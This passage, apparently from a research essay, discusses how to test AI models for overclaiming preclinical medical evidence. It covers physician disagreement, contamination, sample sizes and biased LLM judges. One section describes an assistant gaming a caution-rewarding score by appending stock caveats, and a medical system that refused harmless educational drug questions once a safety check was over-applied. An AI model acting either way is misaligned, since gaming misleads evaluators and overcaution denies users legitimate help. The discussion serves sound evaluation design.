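**Expert panels** can judge an answer immediately, including whether its wording goes too far, but experts disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. They disagreed least on criteria about hedging, at 19%, compared with 30% on criteria about asking the user for more information.

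Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases when a question was ambiguous or left out information, but on 13% when the medical evidence itself was uncertain, the same as when there was no uncertainty. This is encouraging for tests that use preclinical findings, where most of the uncertainty is in the evidence. Testers should tell the panel who is asking, what the assistant read and when it searched, so that missing context doesn't cause disagreement.

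Panel members can agree and still be wrong. The researchers who forecast the results of the Brazilian replications were too optimistic overall. So panels are better suited to judging whether an answer fits the evidence than to predicting whether a treatment will work.

### When the model has already read the outcome

A model's training data may include the result of a replication or trial, a problem called **contamination**. The model could then give a mouse finding a low chance of recurring because it memorized the failure, not because it detected the weak design. Mohole and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model relies on the text or on information from its training. Many of the claims they tested came from retracted papers, so a model might have memorized the retraction. *Not too long do read* (2025) also found some memorized training data when models summarized scientific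 papers.

Newer findings reduce this risk, but their trial results can take years to arrive. Among treatments that reached a randomized trial, the median wait from the first animal study was seven years. A mouse finding published after a model's training data ends will probably have no trial result until long after developers have replaced the model. Testers can partly avoid this by using old findings with new outcomes, such as a trial that reports this month on a compound first tested in mice years ago, though few trials will qualify at any one time.

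Hiding a compound's name helps, but a model may still recognize an unusual result. Testers can also ask the model for a probability before showing it the paper, as Igoe and colleagues did with some of their biological hypotheses. If the model already separates successes from failures well, that ability can't come from the paper. It might come from memorized outcomes or from broad knowledge of similar drugs, and this check doesn't distinguish between them.

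Research agents could find the outcome online, so testers should also limit them to a fixed collection of documents from before the result was known. In ordinary use, an assistant that knows about a failed replication should mention it. That knowledge is a problem only in tests of how well the assistant judges evidence.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose one assistant overclaims in 25% of its answers and another in 12%. Singha Roy and colleagues found about these rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna when both had full documents and careful instructions. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed from each assistant is roughly:

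n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and significance level.

n = 7.85 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.13² ≈ 136

A slightly more exact formula gives 139, so a test needs about 140 answers per condition. Smaller differences need far more answers, about 1,100 per condition to tell 25% from 20%.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Five answers about the same compound are likely to share errors, so they provide less information than answers about five different compounds. With five answers per compound and a correlation of 0.3 among those five, the required number of answers rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, to about 310.

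Giving both assistants the same papers can reduce the number of papers needed. Suppose only the first assistant overclaims on 16% of papers, only the second on 3%, and both on 9%. The overall rates are still 25% and 12%, but about 86 papers are enough because the comparison depends only on the papers where the assistants differ.

The proposed test could reasonably start with 140 invented findings. With 18 answers per finding, each assistant would give 2,520 answers, too many for most teams to score by hand.

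### How reliable AI judges are

Developers often use a language model as a judge to score answers, but it may penalize the caution it is supposed to reward. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were correct. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers without these phrases, but only 48% with them. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell only from 95% to 92%. The phrases didn't sway human judges. These models are old, and current judges may do better, but developers can easily repeat the test before trusting a new judge.

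*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that judges can also favor their own writing or an answer because of its position. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report that their medical system scored 62.7 on HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That 3.2-point difference is almost as large as the system's 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians. The system runs on Gemini models, so Gemini may have favored it, or Gemini may be more lenient in general. Cruz and Rey-Blanco recommend using several independent judges.

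Narrow questions should make a judge's work easier to check. "Does the sentence with the main claim name the species?" has a clear answer, and the judge can quote the words that support it. "Is this answer well calibrated?" leaves much more room for bias. People should also score a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's scores, which would reveal how often the judge misses an overclaim and how often it flags a sound answer. Testers can then correct the overall rate:

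true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of overclaims and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers. If it flags 27.5% of an assistant's answers, the true overclaim rate is (0.275 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 25%. This formula corrects the rate, but the judge's errors still make the estimate less precise. True rates of 25% and 12% would appear as 27.5% and 18.4%, and telling them apart would take about 330 answers per condition, compared with 140 for a judge that made no errors. The correction also fails if the judge makes more errors on one assistant's answers than on another's, so people need to check a sample from each.

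### Learning to add stock caveats

If developers train an assistant on a score that rewards caution, it may learn to end every answer with a stock warning such as "More research is needed, so consult a healthcare professional."

A length penalty won't prevent this. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that response length can influence automated grading, and HealthBench Professional subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. At that rate, adding a stock caveat of 200 characters lowers the score by about 0.6 points if the answer is already over 2,000 characters, and has no penalty if the answer stays under that limit. A single criterion that rewards hedging could easily add more points than the caveat loses.

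Rubrics can penalize indiscriminate caution if they include cases where it does harm. Cruz and Rey-Blanco gave their system a safety check for dangerous combinations of drugs and patients. When they applied the check to every kind of task, the system's score fell by 13.8 points in a 50-case trial because it began refusing harmless educational requests that mentioned drugs. They then limited the check to documents such as prescriptions and discharge instructions.

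Matched texts provide the same protection. A warning that the evidence is too weak to guide treatment would be right for the mouse paper and wrong for the two large trials, so an assistant that always added it would lower one error rate and raise the other. Testers could also extract the caveats from the answers, remove any names, and ask people which version of the paper each caveat came from. If people guessed right only a third of the time, the caveats would carry no information about the stage of testing.

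A short, repeated caveat can be useful. "In mice", for example, is informative because it appears only when the subjects were mice. An assistant could still learn to copy the species from a paper while exaggerating everything else, so testers should keep some papers secret and write new ones regularly.

### What readers come to believe

Scores for wording only indirectly measure what matters most, which is whether people have roughly the right beliefs after reading an answer. An answer could meet every criterion and still leave readers' expectations too high, as the cautious news stories did in the trial by Boutron and colleagues.

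Researchers could randomly assign each participant to read one AI-written answer about one version of a paper about a compound. Participants would then say who or what received the compound and whether a doctor could prescribe it today, and estimate how many of 100 treatments with similar evidence would eventually be approved. One comparison group would answer the same questions without reading anything, to show what people already assume, and another would first read an answer written by an expert.

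The gap in readers' expectations between versions would be especially informative. Suppose one assistant's readers expect 40 of 100 treatments to succeed after the mouse paper and 50 after the large trials, while another assistant's readers expect 12 and 60. The second assistant has conveyed the difference in evidence much better, although 12 is still too high, since only about 5% of treatments tested in animals are approved. Stock caveats might lower both numbers, but they wouldn't widen the gap.

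Researchers should also ask readers what they would do, such as stop taking a current medicine or ask a doctor about the compound. Repeating the questions a week later would show whether readers who remember the hopeful result also remember which species was tested.

A study needs about 390 readers in each of two groups to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between them. It should include many different answers, since testing one answer shows only how well that answer worked. Such a study is too expensive to repeat for every new model. Researchers could instead run one occasionally to learn which automatic scores predict readers' beliefs, and developers could use those scores between studies.

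Using language models as simulated readers would be cheaper than recruiting people, but the models could misjudge how an answer affects a patient's family. In *Generics in science communication*, the two models tested took research conclusions to apply more widely than laypeople did. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.
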